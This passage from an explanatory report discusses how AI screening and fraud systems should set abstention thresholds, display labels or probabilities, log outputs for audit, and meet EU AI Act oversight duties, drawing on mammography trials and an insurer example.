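Some of the German results bear on premise 5. Alerts led radiologists to change their minds about 1,077 women whose scans they had first judged unsuspicious, and 204 of these women had cancer. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI had tagged "normal", and 20 of them had cancer. The AI and the radiologists therefore each caught some of the other's mistakes, but the radiologists recalled about 95 women for each cancer they found among the "normal" scans.

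These figures don't cover the unlabelled scans, where premise 5 matters most. The German researchers cite an earlier simulation by Leibig and colleagues in which the AI decided the cases it was confident about and radiologists decided the rest. Together they did better than either did alone. The simulation supports the premise for trained radiologists, though it used old scans.

The German researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" scans, recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI, and the number of cancers found would still have been about 17% higher. A Spanish trial has since tried leaving low-risk scans unread. According to cancer.fr, this reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection by 15.2%, but recalls rose by 14.8%. The software and the screening programs differed, so the German calculation may have been right for Germany. But it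 assumed that radiologists would judge the remaining scans as before, and they might not.

The German and Swedish studies both compared AI with no AI, so they don't show whether labels work better than probabilities. They also can't isolate the effect of labels. In Germany, radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing which software to use, and some preferred the AI software for "normal" scans and their usual software for the rest. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the AI group still received tags, alerts and marked image regions together. The Swedish study assigned scans at random, but its AI group differed from the group without AI in the number of readers, the visible scores, the marks on the images and the instruction about the top 1%.

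### Developers, organizations and overseers

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 screening studies and recorded how each chose its cut-offs. Three used the vendor's default, four used values fixed on outside data, and one used a value from internal validation. Two chose a cut-off to reach a target, one tuned it on the test data, and two had none because they only displayed the AI's output. None of these categories involves setting a cut-off based on the consequences of each type of error.

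A small change in a cut-off can have large effects. In a Danish simulation that Sossavi and colleagues include, Transpara replaced the second radiologist. The researchers tried two cut-offs on its ten-point scale, one to match human sensitivity and the other to match human specificity:

| Cut-off | Cancers found per 10,000 women | Recalls per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| 9.57 | 55 | 336 |
| 9.71 | 51 | 271 |

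With the lower cut-off, the screening program finds about four more cancers and recalls 65 more women, or about 16 for each additional cancer. The program has a better claim than the developer to decide whether that is worthwhile, because it answers to the women and pays for the tests.

The developer still has to supply the technical knowledge, since the same score can mean different things in different places. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes a British study in which the developer used 10,000 local cases from each of two centers to choose a threshold that suited each center's recall rate. The developer planned to do the same at any other center before clinical use. Software updates create similar work. The German study's software went through ten updates, three of which changed the AI models.

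Doku proves that accuracy on the answered cases never falls as the threshold rises if and only if, at every possible threshold, answers to the cases just below it are no more accurate than answers to those above it. Where this condition fails, raising the threshold removes better answers than it keeps, so organizations can check the condition before raising a threshold. In a test with film ratings, Doku used the number of past ratings as a sign of confidence. When people's tastes changed over time, this signal violated the condition as often as random abstention did. Signals that reflected recent behavior did better but still sometimes violated it. An organization should therefore repeat the check as new cases arrive.

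Individual overseers know the most about the case in front of them, and the best threshold can depend on how suspicious they already are. But if every investigator chose her own threshold, similar customers would receive different treatment, and a busy investigator could shrink the abstention zone to reduce her workload. As a workable compromise, the organization could set a default and let overseers depart from it in individual cases if they record a reason. Some chatbots can take a target from the user, but the training experiments showed that they follow it poorly.

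### Too few reviewers

The size of the abstention zone can depend more on how much time reviewers have than on how harmful errors are. Bondi and colleagues capped deferrals at 1% of photographs. They estimated that conservation staff would then have to check about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most three hours instead of 302.

When there are more open cases than reviewers can handle, the organization should start with those where a review prevents the most harm. Suppose the insurer can review only ten of its twenty open claims, both kinds of error are equally bad, and it has the better investigator, who misses one fraud in five. Her review cuts the chance of error from 30% to 9.5% on a claim with a 30% chance of fraud, but only from 20% to 17% on a claim with an 80% chance. Ten reviews would therefore prevent about two errors on average if spent on the 30% claims,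 but only 0.3 if spent on the 80% claims. If the queue lists every claim only as "possible", the insurer can't tell which reviews to do first.

The procedure for open cases can matter as much as the labels. Sossavi and colleagues include a Turkish simulation in which software sorted scans into green, orange and red. When one radiologist read every scan and a second reread the flagged ones, screening found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 5.9% of the women. When the software cleared green scans and recalled red ones, and a single radiologist decided the orange ones, screening found 5.4 cancers per 1,000 and recalled 4.5%. The researchers had tuned the cut-off on the same scans, so these figures may be too favorable.

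### When some groups wait more often

A single threshold can leave one group's cases open much more often than another's. It can also make the remaining answers worse for that group, even while average accuracy improves. Suppose an insurer's model knows little about new customers:

| Customers | Claims | Accuracy if the model answers all | Share left open | Accuracy on answered claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
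| Established | 900 | 92.9% | 11% | 97% |
| New | 100 | 62% | 60% | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 89.8% | 16% | 94.8% |

The new customers' claims do not meet Doku's condition. The model is right on 70% of the claims it is unsure about but only 50% of those it is confident about, so abstaining removes its better answers. An insurer that looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the zone was working well.

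Jones, Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this effect in image and text classifiers in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). To detect it, an organization has to record coverage and selective accuracy for each group, which is not always possible. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the Swedish trial had no data on race or ethnicity, so nobody can check whether its results differed along those lines.

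Longer waits can themselves be harmful, and Sargeant and colleagues' concern about sending some loan applicants into a separate process also applies here. Setting separate thresholds for each group could equalize the waits, but treating people differently by group may be unlawful. Collecting better information about new customers would avoid that legal problem.

### Abstaining to avoid blame

A vendor whose contract rewards selective accuracy has a reason to widen the zone. On the hundred claims, leaving twenty open raised the calibrated model's accuracy from 91% to 95%. With boundaries at 4% and 96%, it would leave every claim open and make no mistakes. The investigators would have to decide every claim, and any errors would appear in their records instead of the vendor's.

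Requiring vendors to report coverage alongside selective accuracy makes this visible, and charging them for each abstention makes it costly. If the system also logs its probabilities, an auditor can score the cases it left open, so a vendor can't avoid being scored by abstaining. On the twenty open claims, the calibrated model's Brier score is 0.185, compared with 0.25 for stating 50% every time, so its probabilities still contained useful information.

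### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems and on the *deployers*, the organizations that use them. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to override or reverse the output and stop the system (copy at activeMind.legal).

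Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, such as those for credit assessment, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, Mondaq's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives August 2, 2028. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit some duties where product law already gives equivalent protection.

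The two articles require neither probabilities nor labels, and a provider could probably comply with either. Labels are easy to misread, so a provider that uses them should disclose the thresholds and how often each label is right.

The law also gives providers more responsibility for overreliance than it gives deployers. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers pays too little attention to design and context as causes of overreliance. An insurer that gives each investigator two minutes per claim encourages her to accept whatever the screen shows, and the software's provider has little control over that.

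### Keeping the probability behind the label

A system can show a label and still keep the probability. Transpara, the software in the Swedish trial, does something similar with a risk score. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that its ten-point score comes from a finer score between 0 and 98. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes a version with three labels, for which the vendor also publishes the expected frequency of cancer:

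| Label | Score | Expected cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 42 or below | 0.25 |
| Intermediate | 43 to 74 | 4 |
| Elevated | 75 to 98 | 167 |

Only one "intermediate" scan in 250 is expected to show cancer, but without the frequencies a reader might take the word to mean roughly even odds. Even an "elevated" scan has only a one-in-six chance of showing cancer.

Auditors must also have access to the stored score. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* reports a test of Transpara on women who later had biopsies. The researchers could not get exact scores for findings in the "low" category, so they treated all of those scores as zero. As a result, they couldn't tell whether a cancer that the software rated "low" had just missed the cut-off or had looked completely harmless.

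A useful log would record the probability, the model version, the thresholds in force, the label on the screen, the overseer's decision and the eventual outcome. The insurer could then test new thresholds on old claims. For example, it could see that lowering its upper threshold from 90% to 67% would have stopped ten more payments without a review, eight of them on fraudulent claims.

Outcomes are often missing for cases that nobody reviewed, so the organization should also check a random sample of those cases. The sample has to be fairly large. Of the 60 claims labeled "not fraudulent" in the batch, three are fraudulent, and a random check of 20 would miss all three 29% of the time.

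Keeping such a log with a general-purpose model requires a suitable output, because the probability the model assigns to a piece of text is not the probability of a diagnosis. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) describes a medical model trained to assign a probability to every answer on a list supplied with the question. Software can then turn those probabilities into a label. On three of four kinds of task, the gap between stated and observed frequencies was 9 to 126 times smaller than for a model that wrote its answers as text, while accuracy was similar. The new model also received more detailed training signals, so the output format may not explain all of the improvement.

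Designers can also choose when the overseer sees the AI's output. The German software held back its alert until the radiologist had made a judgment, and the Swedish radiologists turned on the image marks only at the end of a reading. An insurer could likewise ask the investigator for her own judgment before showing her the probability. The number would then be less likely to sway her first impression. The insurer would also get a record of how often she is right on each kind of claim, which it needs to decide which claims to send her.
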